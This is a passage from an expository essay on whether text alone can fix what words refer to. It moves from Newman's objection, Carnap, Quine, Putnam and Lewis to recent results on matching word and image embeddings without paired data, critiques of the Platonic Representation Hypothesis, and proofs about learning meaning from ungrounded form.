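and π is an isomorphism by construction. The same recipe works for any structure, however complicated and with however many relations. In *Is Structure Not Enough?* (Votsis, 2003), the philosopher Ioannis Votsis sets out a general version, in which the collection may also contain objects to spare. Because the hub has no symmetries apart from moving nothing, each of the 5,040 pairings produces a different relation, so the seven objects form a hub in 5,040 different ways. Someone who learns only that they form a hub in some way or other has learned how many there are and nothing else.

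Newman accepted that a real relation differs from a mere list of pairs, which is what "linked" may seem to be. He called a relation "fictitious" if its only property is that it holds between the things it holds between, but he showed that relations that are not fictitious are easy to find. Suppose we already know one structure that four events form, which lets us name them a, α, β and γ. We now want a relation that connects a to each of the other three and connects nothing else. "Denoted by letters of different alphabets" does this without being a list of pairs.

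Newman argued that Russell could not dismiss this relation as trivial and say he meant an important one, because Russell had no way to rank the candidates. Russell claimed to know only which things the relation held between, and that is the same for every candidate. Importance would have to be a basic, unanalysable quality of the world, which Newman thought absurd. Giving the relation a name like "causal continuity" would not help, since on Russell's principles the name could only mean "whatever relation produces this structure".

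Newman concluded that we must know at least one relation directly. He suggested causal proximity, which is roughly the relation between events that happen next to each other. Saying that the world has structure W with respect to causal proximity is a substantial claim, but it requires some knowledge that is not structural. Newman pointed out that someone could then ask why we shouldn't know other qualities directly too. According to Votsis, Russell soon wrote to Newman admitting that he had been wrong to say we know only structure. However, Landini (2017), in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, argues that the printed text of the letter is missing a crucial "not", which would change our reading of how Russell understood the challenge.

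### How much does the objection prove?

Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, distinguishes two readings of the objection, which differ over what structural knowledge is. On the first, structural knowledge is what remains when we replace every non-logical word in a theory with "some relation or other". We then know only how many things there are, as Newman said. On the second, we know the structure that the relations among the objects actually have, but not which objects they are. Lutz argues that this knowledge is far from trivial, and that on this reading Newman's objection simply expresses the view Russell held.

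For any seven towns, some relation arranges them as a hub, but the claim that the railway does so is false if the track runs through all seven in a straight line. Newman made a similar point when he wrote that the only important statements about structure concern a given, definite relation.

A learner that has only text falls under both readings. It can observe which words occur near which. This is a definite relation among definite items, and what the learner knows about its pattern could easily have been false. But if the learner concludes that the words stand for some things or other, connected in some way with the same pattern, any sufficiently large collection of things would make that conclusion true.

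Votsis defends structural knowledge by arguing that a result can be informative even if mathematics could have supplied it. We can work out by arithmetic that 133 and 123 make 256, but we still learn something about two piles of objects when we count them. In *Structuralism, Empiricism, and Newman's Objection*, Bueno and Meier (2019) report Peter Ainsworth's reply that "eggs is eggs" would be no more important if somebody had discovered it by experiment. Bueno and Meier side with Votsis because empirical results depend on how the world happens to be. That seems right for relations that people can observe. For unobserved relations, Votsis relies on Russell's assumption that they share the structure of the observed ones, and this assumption about how the two are connected is not part of the structure.

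Modern versions of the objection concern theories that keep their ordinary words for observable things and replace the remaining terms with "some relation or other". Philosophers call the result a Ramsey sentence. *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism* (2013) points out that such a sentence must get the observations right to be true, so it is a mistake, though a common one, to think that it states only how many things there are. But as William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman argued in 1985, once a consistent theory gets the observations right, the rest of its Ramsey sentence is automatically true, as long as there are enough things.

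This bears on Harnad's proposal that words learned through the senses could support all the others. What "zebra" refers to is fixed, because its definition uses only words that already refer. But a word that is merely connected to words learned through the senses, and not defined by them, could still stand for many different things.

### Founded relations

Carnap had noticed much the same problem independently and discussed it in three optional sections of his book. He had tried to build the concepts of science from a single relation between moments of experience, which holds when someone remembers one moment as similar to another. He wanted to remove even the name of this relation, so that only logic remained. But if we reshuffle the moments of experience and carry the relation along with them, every statement in the system stays true, although its symbols now mean something different.

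His solution was to consider only "founded" relations, those that correspond to a natural connection that people can experience. The pairs in a reshuffled relation usually have nothing in common that anyone could experience. He could then define his basic relation as the only founded relation for which it is true that the colours form a three-dimensional space. He could not define "founded". He suggested accepting it as a basic concept of logic, on the grounds that it applies to every subject matter, but admitted that this left an unresolved problem.

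The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Carnap's *Aufbau* explains why "founded" is not a logical notion, contrary to the suggestion. By the logician Alfred Tarski's standard test, a notion is logical only if it stays the same however we exchange things for one another. "Three" passes, because three cats are still three things after we exchange them for cherries. "Founded" fails, because Carnap introduced it to distinguish a relation from copies made by exchanging the things it relates, which a logical notion cannot do.

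Bueno and Meier revive founded relations to answer Newman, but they accept that this means giving up pure structuralism. On their approach, scientists state at the outset whether a theory is about particles, genes or markets, so the claim that those things have the right structure is not trivial.

### Cats and cherries

In the 1960s the Harvard philosopher W. V. Quine applied the reshuffling to language as a whole. He used a *proxy function*, a one-to-one function f that assigns every object a stand-in. Each word is then reinterpreted to apply to the stand-ins of the things it used to apply to. If P is a word's old interpretation and P′ is its new one, P′(f(x)) is true exactly when P(x) was. One of Quine's functions maps every physical object to the rest of the universe. "Fido" then names the universe minus Fido, and "barks" is true of that object exactly when Fido barks. No sentence changes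 from true to false. Quine held that people test their sentences against experience only as wholes, so no observation could favour one interpretation over the other. He concluded that there is no absolute fact about what a word refers to, only facts relative to some way of translating it. Votsis draws on this to argue that Russell's critics ask too much, because nobody can single out particular relations in the way they demand.

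Someone might hope to rule out strange interpretations by considering when a sentence *would* be true, as well as whether it is. Hilary Putnam, also at Harvard, showed in 1981 that this doesn't help. He invented two words, "cat*" and "mat*", that apply to different things in different circumstances:

| Circumstances | "cat*" applies to | "mat*" applies to |
|---|---|---|
| A cat is on a mat, and a cherry is on a tree | cherries | trees |
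| A cat is on a mat, and no cherry is on a tree | cats | mats |
| No cat is on a mat | cherries | quarks |

In the first row, "A cat* is on a mat*" means that a cherry is on a tree, which is true there. In the second row it means that a cat is on a mat, which is also true. In the third row it means that a cherry is on a quark, which is false. The sentence is therefore true in exactly the same circumstances as "A cat is on a mat". But in the actual world, where some cats are on mats and some cherries are on trees, "cat*" applies to cherries. Putnam proved that one can reinterpret every word in a language at once in a similar way, without changing the circumstances in which any sentence is true.

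Reinterpreting terms while keeping every sentence true doesn't require the world to have any symmetries. If someone swaps the names of two stations in the hub and "connected by rail" keeps its meaning, some sentence about the railway becomes false. But Quine and Putnam can reinterpret relation words along with names, and then every sentence stays true. Only one of the 5,040 matchings works when "connected" has a fixed meaning, but all of them work when it can be reinterpreted. Carnap's map and Newman's objection are therefore compatible, since Carnap's solver knows what the lines stand for and Newman assumes that nobody does.

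### "Just more theory"

Putnam's target was metaphysical realism, which *Realism and Reason* (Putnam, 1977) describes as the view that the world is independent of any representation we have of it, so that we might be unable to represent it correctly at all. David Lewis reconstructs the argument in *Putnam's Paradox* (Lewis, 1984). In his opening example, a detective uses the name "Jack the Ripper" for whoever committed certain murders. The name refers to the person who fits the description, and this works because the other words in the description already refer to things. If every word in the language got its reference this way at once, the words would refer to whatever made the speakers' total theory true. By Newman's reasoning, which Lewis acknowledges as an anticipation of Putnam's, there would be countless ways to assign references that make the theory true. A consistent theory could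 then be wrong only about how many things there are.

Lewis found this incredible and inferred that something besides fitting the theory must constrain reference. Causation is an obvious candidate. Cats, not cherries, caused people to start using the word "cat", and perhaps this is why it refers to cats. Putnam retorted that a causal constraint is "just more theory". If we add the sentence "words refer to what causes people to use them", then "cause" needs an interpretation like any other word. An interpretation on which "cat" refers to cherries can also make "cause" refer to a different relation, cause*, such that cherries cause* people to use the word "cat". The added sentence is then true, even though "cat" still refers to cherries.

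Lewis answers, partly crediting Michael Devitt, that a correct interpretation has to conform to the constraint on reference itself, not just make a sentence about the constraint true. Cherries may cause* people to say "cat", but they don't cause them to, so the interpretation is wrong no matter which sentences it makes true. Putnam could ask what "cause" refers to in this answer, then in the next answer, and so on without end. Lewis accepts that the defender cannot win a debate under these rules, but points out that the defender's account could still be correct.

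This reply makes a persuasive case that something outside the theory could fix reference. It doesn't establish that causation does, and Lewis himself preferred a different constraint. It also requires giving up an idea that many people find natural, which Putnam expressed as "We interpret our languages or nothing does". If Lewis is right, speakers do not decide everything about how their words refer.

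Searle's answer to the robot reply resembles Putnam's retort, because Searle treated the camera's input as just more symbols. Anyone who accepts Lewis's answer to Putnam therefore has reason to doubt Searle's answer too.

### Natural properties

Lewis took his preferred constraint from G. H. Merrill. It applies to the things that words refer to, not to speakers or their causal history. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), Lewis treats a property as the class of things that have it, so a donkey is a member of the property of being a donkey. There are far more classes than anyone could want words for, and most are arbitrary collections. A few contain things that really resemble one another, and Lewis argues that these "natural" classes are better candidates for reference.

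Naturalness comes in degrees. The most natural properties are the fundamental ones that physicists look for, such as mass and charge. Cats and pencils are less natural, because describing them in terms of fundamental physics would take a long chain of definitions. Arbitrary jumbles would take a far longer chain. People can still refer to unnatural things if they try, as Lewis does with an object made up of the coffee in his cup, some ink, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe. The correct interpretation of a language is the one that best balances making its speakers' theory true against giving their words natural referents. Some vagueness remains, but a theory can once again be false, because the interpretations that would make it true may be too unnatural to count.

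Putnam called this "spooky" and "medieval-sounding". Lewis replied that physicists already claim to discover which properties are fundamental, so anyone who takes physics at face value is committed to something similar. Van Fraassen, in a later article also called *Putnam's Paradox*, calls the position "anti-nominalism" because it requires a real division between natural and arbitrary classes. The position is close to the idea Newman dismissed as absurd, that some relations are objectively more important than others.

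Even if we accept that division, naturalness may not always be enough to fix what a word stands for. Cherries seem about as natural a class as cats, so naturalness gives us little reason to choose between them if we consider only what "cat" applies to in the actual world. The unnatural part is the rule that switches between cherries and cats as circumstances change. Votsis's discussion of Newman includes a harder case. If someone paints a line between every two people in a group who know each other, then "acquainted with" and "joined by a painted line" hold between exactly the same pairs, and both are ordinary relations. A pattern that fits one fits the other, so something other than the pattern has to determine which of the two a word stands for.

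### When structure is enough

These arguments allow an exact statement of when structure determines reference. Suppose that some symbols have relations R₁, …, Rₙ among them, and some things in the world have relations S₁, …, Sₙ. The structure determines what every symbol stands for if:

1. something besides the pattern settles which things the symbols are about and which S corresponds to each R;
2. at least one matching of symbols to things preserves all these relations and gives every anchor its correct referent; and
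3. the only symmetry of the symbols that leaves every anchor in place is the one that moves nothing.

Without anchors, the third condition requires the symbols to have no symmetries at all, as in the hub. If they do have symmetries, the structure can still determine some of the symbols, as it did the middle station in the line of three. Whether one could invert someone's colours without anyone noticing depends partly on this condition, specifically on whether the similarities among colours have a symmetry.

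The conditions assume that the symbols cover everything they are compared with. A map of only part of a network is harder to match to the network. A line of three stations fits into the seven-station hub in six places, in either direction, which makes twelve matchings instead of two. Text also describes only part of the world, sometimes incorrectly, so an exact match can't be expected. To fix what the terms stand for, the best approximate match has to be clearly better than its rivals.

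Philosophers disagree most about the first condition. Carnap's solver meets it by going to look at the railways, and researchers who match words to images meet it by choosing to compare similarities among words with similarities among images. In both cases a person supplies the comparison. Lewis's answer to Putnam implies that the condition could also hold without anyone's help, because of causal connections or natural properties that the learner knows nothing about. The learner's symbols would then have definite referents, even if the learner could not find out what they were.

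## Can words be matched to things by comparing patterns alone?

Bender and Koller thought it ridiculous to expect a model trained on text and unconnected photos to count the jumping dogs in a picture. Researchers have since written programs for almost exactly this situation. Using an idea from translation, the programs compare the similarities among words with the similarities among images, much as Carnap compared two maps of the same railways. They match words to images far better than chance.

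### Translating without a dictionary

Suppose one model learns word embeddings from English text and another learns them from Italian text. Each model represents words as points in a space. The direction of the axes is arbitrary, because rotating all the points together doesn't change the distances between them. People write about much the same things in both languages, so the two clouds of points may have similar shapes. If they do, some rotation of one cloud will put "cat" near *gatto* and "dog" near *cane*.

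Anyone with a list of known translations can calculate this rotation directly. In *Word Translation Without Parallel Data* (2018), Alexis Conneau and colleagues looked for it without a list. *Shared Geometry as a Rosetta Stone* (Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues, 2026) describes how such methods train two components against each other. One rotates the words of the first language, and the other learns to distinguish the rotated words from those of the second language. When the second component can no longer tell them apart, the clouds roughly coincide, and a word's nearest neighbour in the other language is a candidate translation.

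However, two clouds can coincide while most of their words lie next to the wrong partners. Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Pairwise to Collective* that these searches can fail even when a suitable map exists. They cite Hartmann, Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard (2018), who examined why two sets of English embeddings made by different algorithms were so hard to align.

A later method, vec2vec, applied the same idea to embeddings of whole passages. Schnaus and colleagues tested it on ten pairs of English text models. They measured error as the share of wrong candidates that land closer to an item than its true partner does, which is 0 for a perfect match and 0.5 for a random one. The average error was 0.41 for vec2vec and practically 0 for their own method, GeoWarP. So the patterns were similar enough to match almost perfectly, but vec2vec usually failed to find the match.

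These methods work best when both bodies of text are about similar subjects. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022) don't assume this similarity in *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*. They prove how much data would be enough in two simplified models of language, and conclude that translating animal communication may be feasible if it is complex enough. Complexity can help by leaving fewer possible matchings, as the irregular railway map did compared with a simple line. It is unknown whether any real animal's calls resemble the simplified models.

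Translation connects words only to other words. An English speaker can learn from it what *gatto* means, but someone who knows neither language would learn only that "cat" and *gatto* correspond. Matching words to images is closer to what Harnad's dictionary learner needs.

### Ten kinds of photograph

Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match!*, began with ten classes of photographs, such as cats, ships and trucks. They averaged the image embeddings in each class, and did the same with the embeddings of short phrases about each class. This gave one ten-by-ten table of distances for the images, X, and another for the words, Y. Their program then looked for the matching π of classes to words that made the tables most alike. In its simplest form, it minimises

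Σ (X(i, j) − Y(π(i), π(j)))²

over all pairs of classes i and j. There are 3,628,800 ways to match ten classes to ten words, few enough to check every one. A random matching gets 10 per cent of the classes right on average. With DINOv2, an image model trained without captions, the best matching got 80 per cent right on one set of photographs and 100 per cent on another.

A nearly optimal matching was much less useful than the optimal one. In one comparison, the optimal matching was correct for every class, while two standard programs that found good but not optimal matchings averaged 34 and 38 per cent correct. A matching can fit fairly well and still be mostly wrong, because swapping a few classes changes the total distance only moderately.

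People had already sorted these photographs into classes, which helped considerably. When Schnaus and colleagues grouped the images by similarity alone, the best combination of models labelled 51 per cent of them correctly. Accuracy also fell as they added classes, even though they used the correct matching to choose the most favourable sets of classes. They mention symmetry as an obstacle, along with abstract concepts such as "freedom of speech", which correspond to nothing in a collection of photographs.

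*RankAlign* (Zhao, Fiorucci and Ballan, 2026) proves a condition under which this kind of matching must succeed. It replaces each similarity with its rank. Suppose "cat" and "dog" are the most similar pair of words (rank 3), followed by "dog" and "ship" (rank 2) and then "cat" and "ship" (rank 1), and the three groups of photographs have the same order of similarities. It scores a matching by multiplying the ranks of corresponding pairs and adding the products. The correct matching scores 3×3 + 2×2 + 1×1 = 14. Swapping cats and dogs gives 3×3 + 2×1 + 1×2 = 13, and no other wrong matching scores higher.

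The general proof uses the fact that a sum of products is largest when both lists are in the same order. The best matching therefore sends every pair to the pair of the same rank. If there are at least three classes and no ties, only one matching does this. In the terms used for railway maps, the structure then has no symmetries.

The order never matches perfectly between real images and words, but ranks still helped. Zhao and colleagues used them to raise accuracy on a set of 100 classes from 15 to 79 per cent with the same search program. However, the image model in that test was CLIP, which had learned from images with captions. Language had already shaped its image embeddings, so the result is only weak evidence about models trained on images alone or text alone.

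### GeoWarP

GeoWarP matches individual images to individual captions, and nobody sorts either into classes first. Schnaus and colleagues tested it on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with captions written by people. Most systems that connect images and text learn from *paired data*, examples in which each image comes with its own caption. GeoWarP got the photographs from one half of the collection and the captions from the other half, so that no photograph's own caption was among them. One model had turned the photographs into embeddings, and a separately trained model had done the same for the captions. The program then works as follows:

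1. It draws 10,000 images and 10,000 captions at random and sorts each set into 30 clusters of similar items.
2. It makes a table of the similarities among the 30 image clusters and another for the 30 caption clusters, and looks for the matching of clusters that makes the tables agree best. It repeats these two steps thirty times with new samples and averages the results.
3. It uses the matched clusters to give each image a provisional caption.
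4. It rotates the image space so that the images lie as close as possible to their provisional captions.
5. It gives the images new provisional captions according to where they now lie, and returns to step 4. After a hundred rounds it stops.

The measure of agreement in step 2, called CKA, is essentially the cosine used earlier to compare rows of word counts, applied to whole tables. Steps 4 and 5 look for the rotation W and the pairing π that minimise

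Σ ‖W xᵢ − y_π(i)‖²

where xᵢ is an image and y_π(i) its provisional caption. If the pairing is fixed, a formula gives the best rotation, and if the rotation is fixed, a standard algorithm gives the best pairing. Finding both together is much harder. Starting from a random pairing usually fails, which is why the program matches clusters first. Every provisional pair is strictly wrong, because the true captions are in the other half of the collection, but a caption of a similar scene is good enough to improve the rotation.

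Schnaus and colleagues tested each of 21 combinations of image and language models on 40,504 new photographs. The average error was 0.154, which means that about 6,200 other captions were closer to a typical photograph than the correct one, compared with about 20,000 by chance. A version of CLIP trained on 400 million image–caption pairs had an error of 0.0006, or about 24 captions. GeoWarP therefore usually finds the right region of the space but not the right caption.

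This is enough for some rough classification. The program places a photograph among the captions and chooses the nearest label of the form "a photo of a dog".

| Test | Score | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 classes, first choice correct | 47.4% | 10% |
| 100 everyday classes, correct label in first five | 30.1% | 5% |
| 100 classes from ImageNet, correct label in first five | 26.5% | 5% |

One of the language models had COCO captions among its training data, which might have made the task easier. To check this, Schnaus and colleagues used GeoWarP to translate captions into the space of an image generator trained only on images. They then tested whether questions about the caption could be answered correctly from the generated picture. The score was 55 per cent with the language model that had trained on the captions and 42 per cent with one that had not, against about 25 per cent for an arbitrary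 map. The method therefore works without earlier exposure to the captions. That exposure may have helped, although the two models also differ in other ways.

GeoWarP also works on some scientific data and fails on others. In one test, it matched measurements of gene activity with measurements of DNA accessibility from the same cells. It separated the four cell types correctly but swapped two of them, as one would expect from an almost symmetrical structure. It did no better than chance at matching galaxies with their spectra, or recordings of brain activity with the words people were typing.

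Across fourteen such kinds of data, the similarity of the two patterns predicted most of the variation in success. But measuring that similarity requires known pairs, so someone without any could not tell in advance whether the patterns were similar enough to match.

### Several models are better than one

Yin and colleagues count a match as a failure if its error is above 0.05. They ran the same 21 combinations of models five times each on COCO, and GeoWarP failed in 68 of the 105 runs. Conneau's method and vec2vec failed in all 105.

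Their own method, ConsensusAlign, relies on the fact that different image models can process the same photographs, so the matches between their embeddings are already known. The same is true of language models and captions. ConsensusAlign joins the embeddings from seven image models end to end and compresses them into one list of 768 numbers per photograph. It does the same with three language models, then runs GeoWarP's search once between the two pooled spaces. None of the 105 cases failed, and the average error fell from 0.1457 to 0.0099, which means that about 400 captions were still closer than the correct one. A rotation calculated from 41,391 true pairs had an error of 0.0036.

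The pooled spaces resembled each other more than the spaces of any single image model and language model did. A plausible explanation is that combining models partly cancels out their individual quirks and keeps what they have in common. So in many of the cases where GeoWarP failed, it missed a match that existed.

The method also worked for translation. Yin and colleagues applied it to English and Chinese sentences from TED talks. The training data never included both a sentence and its translation. For 89.5 per cent of English test sentences, the nearest Chinese sentence was the correct translation, compared with 92.9 per cent for a rotation calculated from known translations.

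ConsensusAlign did no better than chance at matching medical scans to their descriptions, or molecules to theirs. A rotation calculated from true pairs had an error of only 0.15 on the scans and 0.056 on the molecules, so a fairly good map existed. But the wrong maps scored higher than this one on the measure of fit that the program was maximising, so a better search would not have helped.

Yin and colleagues' partial remedy is to check whether other combinations of models lead to the same pairs. On COCO, the check distinguished good maps from bad ones very reliably, and it correctly flagged the scans and molecules as failures. But the threshold that worked on COCO rejected 13 of 20 successful maps on another collection of images.

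### Do all models converge on one pattern?

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as neural networks improve, they converge on the same statistical model of reality, whether they learn from text, images or something else. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. On this view, images and sentences would both be shadows of one world, so good models of either would recover the same structure.

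*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the evidence, which came mainly from 1,024 images and texts from Wikipedia. For each image, Huh and colleagues used an image model to list the ten most similar images and a language model to list the ten most similar texts, then counted how many items were on both lists. Better language models had more overlap with image models, but the overlap was small. For the pair of models that Koepke and colleagues studied most, it was 13.5 per cent, or between one and two items out of ten.

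When Koepke and colleagues expanded the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million, the overlap fell to 0.8 per cent, still well above chance. In a small collection, a photograph of a car may have the same nearest neighbour in both models because there is only one other car. In a large one, its nearest neighbour in the image model may be another car in the same pose, while the nearest in the language model may be a caption about the same make. Two image models continued to agree with each other as the collection grew. The improvement with better language models also levelled off among recent ones. Koepke and colleagues conclude that image and language models share broad categories but arrange the items within each category differently.

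Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some common measures of similarity give higher scores to larger models even when there is no relationship. Two unrelated sets of embeddings score roughly d/n, where d is the number of values in each embedding and n is the number of items, and larger models tend to have a larger d. They also have more layers, and researchers usually report the highest score among all pairs of layers, which rises with the number of pairs even if the scores are noise.

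Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling one model's items many times, so that images no longer matched their texts, and calculating how high a score could be by chance. After the correction, measures of the items' overall arrangement no longer showed convergence, but measures of which items are neighbours still did, although the distances between neighbours did not agree. The team instead suggested an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on which items are near each other.

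Gröger and colleagues call the surviving agreement local, while Koepke and colleagues call it coarse. Both terms may describe the same thing, as Koepke and colleagues argue, because the ten nearest items out of about a thousand are the nearest 1 per cent, which is a broad category. GeoWarP's results fit this reading. When its developers divided items into clusters, image and language models matched much better on the relations between clusters than on the relations between items within a cluster.

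Researchers disagree partly over what would count as convergence. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, rank the criteria from weak to strong and show that the hypothesis claims agreement by the strongest, while the evidence for it uses one of the weakest. Junwon You, Mihyun Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, find that models agree more on which items are related than on how far apart they are, both among neighbours and in the overall arrangement. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models share structure but rejects the Platonic explanation. Huh and colleagues describe reality as a probability distribution over events, and the paper objects that a distribution is not a representation, so representations cannot converge to it.

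### What the matching program starts with

Bender and Koller's test now looks less ridiculous, because text and unconnected photographs can be matched well enough to pick out many of the dogs. However, these methods lose the kind of detail needed to count how many of the dogs are jumping. More importantly, the matching program has the embeddings of both the words and the images, as Carnap's solver had both maps, while a text-only model has only those of the words. Similarly, the octopus might be able to work out which pictures go with "coconut", but only if someone gave it the pictures.

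Researchers also supply the comparison that Newman's objection calls for, by building into the program the assumption that similar captions go with similar images. This assumption is modest, and a learner given both text and images might well start with something like it, but the learner would still need the images. The experiments therefore show that text contains much of the structure needed to match words to kinds of image, but they don't show that a model can make the match from text alone.

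Even this may be too generous, because people wrote the captions while looking at photographs. Two captions are often similar because their writers saw similar scenes. Schnaus and colleagues ruled out one version of this worry by matching COCO's photographs with descriptions from a different collection, which left no true pairs to rediscover. The average error rose only from 0.154 to 0.236. But the writers of those descriptions were also looking at photographs. Most text isn't written this way, and Schnaus and colleagues acknowledge that text from the web may share less structure with images.

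Another of their experiments suggests that ordinary text does contain some of the right structure. They gave short captions to a language model, asked it to imagine what the scene would look like, and used the embedding of its answer instead of the caption's. On COCO, this made the pattern of the captions more similar to that of the images, presumably because the model added visual details it had learned from other text. With long and detailed captions, it made the match worse. The details the model added also came originally from people who could see, as does nearly everything written about how things look. This explains how text came to have the right structure, but it is not an objection to the claim that text has it.

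Finally, an image is not the thing it shows. The embedding of a photograph of a dog is a list of numbers, like the embedding of the word "dog", and matching the two lists does not by itself make either of them about dogs. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the Platonic hypothesis needs an account of what fixes the content of a representation, since without one researchers may mistake a spurious correlation for a representation. For instance, an image model might respond to dogs but also to foxes in poor light. Its state could then represent dogs, or dogs and badly lit foxes, or a certain combination of shape and fur. Finding a similar pattern in a language model would not settle which of these the state represents.

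The photograph is connected to a particular dog because light from the dog reached the camera. That connection comes from how the photograph was made, and it would be the same whatever the pattern of the embeddings. If Lewis was right that something outside a theory can fix what its words refer to, the connection could help fix what the matched word stands for. Whoever took the photographs supplied this connection, and the matching program didn't need any information about it.

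## How much of what speakers mean can be recovered from text in principle?

The matching programs needed someone to supply the photographs. A learner that has only text may still find clues to meaning in it, because people mostly write what they believe. For example, "this cat is the cat that Mary owns" links two expressions for the same animal. Bender and Koller conceded a similar point about code, where unit tests record what a program should output. Researchers have since tried to prove how much meaning an ideal learner with unlimited text could recover from such clues.

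### An oracle for sameness

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, gave the learner more help than any real text could. Programmers write lines such as "assert x == 3", which stop a program unless the two sides are equal, and they usually write assertions that hold. In place of these scattered hints, the proofs use an *assertion oracle*, an imaginary device that answers any question about whether two expressions have the same value. For expressions e and e′ in a context κ, which is the text on either side of them:

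ℵ(e, e′ | κ) = 1 if e and e′ have the same value in κ, and 0 otherwise

The learner's goal is *emulation*, which requires two programs. The first, μ, may consult the oracle and turns each expression into a representation, such as a number. The second, δ, receives two representations and a context, and must decide without the oracle whether the expressions have the same value in that context. The same two programs must work for every language in a given class, because the learner is not told in advance which language it faces.

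Merrill and colleagues proved that emulation is possible for *strongly transparent* languages, in which every expression has the same value wherever it can occur. A language of sums is strongly transparent, because "2+6" is always 8. Python is not, because x may be 2 in one program and 5 in another. The proof is a recipe for μ:

1. List all possible strings in a fixed order, with shorter ones first.
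2. To represent an expression, go down the list and ask the oracle whether each string has the same value as the expression.
3. Stop at the first yes and use that string's position in the list as the representation.

The search always ends, because it reaches the expression itself if nothing earlier matches. It stops at "8" for "2+6", "4+4" and "8", so all three get the same number, and δ only has to check whether two numbers are equal. A similar method works for other relations between expressions, although each representation then becomes a huge table of the oracle's answers.

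The learner finds out that "2+6" and "8" have the same value, but not what that value is. If we swapped the values using one of Quine's proxy functions, the oracle would give the same answers, so the learner could not detect the change however many questions it asked. Merrill and colleagues accept that a system without grounding cannot understand meaning if meaning depends on which things in the world words refer to. They asked whether text is enough even for the more modest goal of emulation.

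### The hidden number

Without strong transparency, a learner can't always recover what speakers mean from text. Merrill and colleagues constructed a family of programming languages, each with its own hidden number m, which is either a whole number or infinity. Every program contains a whole number n and a function called leq(), which returns True if n is less than m and False otherwise. The learner has to decide in which programs leq() has the same value as True.

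Suppose a learner asks about the programs where n is 5, 40 and 1,000, and the oracle says yes each time. The hidden number could be infinite, or it could be 1,001. The oracle's answers are the same in both cases, so μ produces the same representations, and δ must give the same verdict on the program where n is 1,001. But in that program leq() is True if the hidden number is infinite and False if it is 1,001, so δ is wrong in one of the two languages. More questions don't help, because the learner has to stop at some point and the hidden number could always be one more than the largest n it has asked about.

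The proof only works if n has no upper limit. If nobody ever writes a program with n above a million, the learner can start by asking about n = 500,000 and halve the remaining range with every answer. After about twenty questions, it has either found the hidden number or established that the number is too large to matter. If the hidden number couldn't be infinite, the learner could also find it by counting upwards until the first no. That wouldn't work in another version, where the hidden item is a finite list of numbers and the function checks whether n is on it.

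The theorem also probably doesn't reveal a weakness specific to text. Someone who could run the programs would see True or False on the screen for each n they tried, which is the same information the learner gets from the oracle. They couldn't distinguish 1,001 from infinity either. The difficulty is generalising from finitely many examples, and grounding would remove it only if it revealed the hidden number directly.

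A less well-known result in the same paper may matter more for real text, which has many authors who disagree. Suppose the oracle answers yes whenever at least one author would accept that two expressions are equal. Merrill and colleagues proved that the oracle's answers then no longer determine which expressions share a value, even if the learner can ask infinitely many questions. A learner might partly get around this by working out which sentences come from authors with the same beliefs.

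### A small logic and Superman

The proofs concern ideal learners, but Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022), in *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, trained a network with the same design as GPT-2 on a small logical language. Its sentences combine T and F with symbols for "and", "or" and "not". The training data consisted of equations between sentences, such as (T ∧ F) = (F ∨ F), none of which had T or F alone on either side.

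To see what the network had learned, they trained a *probe*, a small model that extracts specific information from another model's internal representations. Given the network's representations of two new sentences, the probe correctly classified whether they had the same value 98.8 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the probe's design. But when the network's training data included a = b but never a = a, the probe did no better than chance.

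Wu and colleagues then changed the language so that a negated T or F could alter what the same symbol meant elsewhere in the sentence. Accuracy fell to about 80 per cent, so losing strong transparency made the task harder but not impossible.

Even a network with the perfect score could not determine from the data which symbol means true, because this logic has a symmetry. If "T" meant false, "F" meant true, and the symbols for "and" and "or" traded meanings, every correct equation in the language would still be correct. In the example above, "true and false" equals "false or false". With the meanings swapped, it becomes "false or true" equals "true and true", which also holds.

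English is not strongly transparent. "Superman" and "Clark Kent" name the same man, but Lois Lane may believe that Superman is a hero without believing that Clark Kent is. Wu and colleagues tested whether GPT-2 and BERT represented this difference, using pairs such as "She wants to meet Yuri Gagarin" and "She wants to meet the first person in space". Probes scored 100 per cent when they could rely on the verb alone, because "want" and "believe" create the difference, unlike "speak". When every sentence contained both kinds of verb, they scored 50 to 51 per cent, which is chance. BERT dates from 2018 and GPT-2 from 2019, so the result is weak evidence about current models.

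### What people bother to say

A corpus shows which sentences come after which. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, proved that this information could be enough to recover *entailment*. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation in which the first is true. For example, "John has at least two cats" entails "John has a cat", but not the other way round.

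The simplest version of the proof assumes that speakers choose at random among the sentences they believe. If p(xy) is the probability that a text begins with x followed by y, then:

x entails y if and only if p(xy) = p(xx)

Suppose John is equally likely to have zero, one, two or three cats, and speakers know how many. They can say that he has at least two cats (x), that he has a cat (y), or something that is always true, and they choose at random among the true sentences. Speakers who know he has two or three cats can choose any of the three, so they say x and then y one time in nine, and they say x twice just as often. Other speakers never say x. Averaged over the four cases, p(xy) and p(xx) are both 1/18, or about 0.056, and because they are equal, x entails y. A speaker who knows that John has exactly one cat may say y twice but never y and then x. This makes p(yy) about 0.118 and p(yx)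 only 0.056, and because they differ, y does not entail x.

Real speakers don't choose at random. According to the philosopher Paul Grice, they try to be informative without saying more than they need to. For speakers like this, the test becomes:

p(xy) / p(x, end) = p(yy) / p(y, end)

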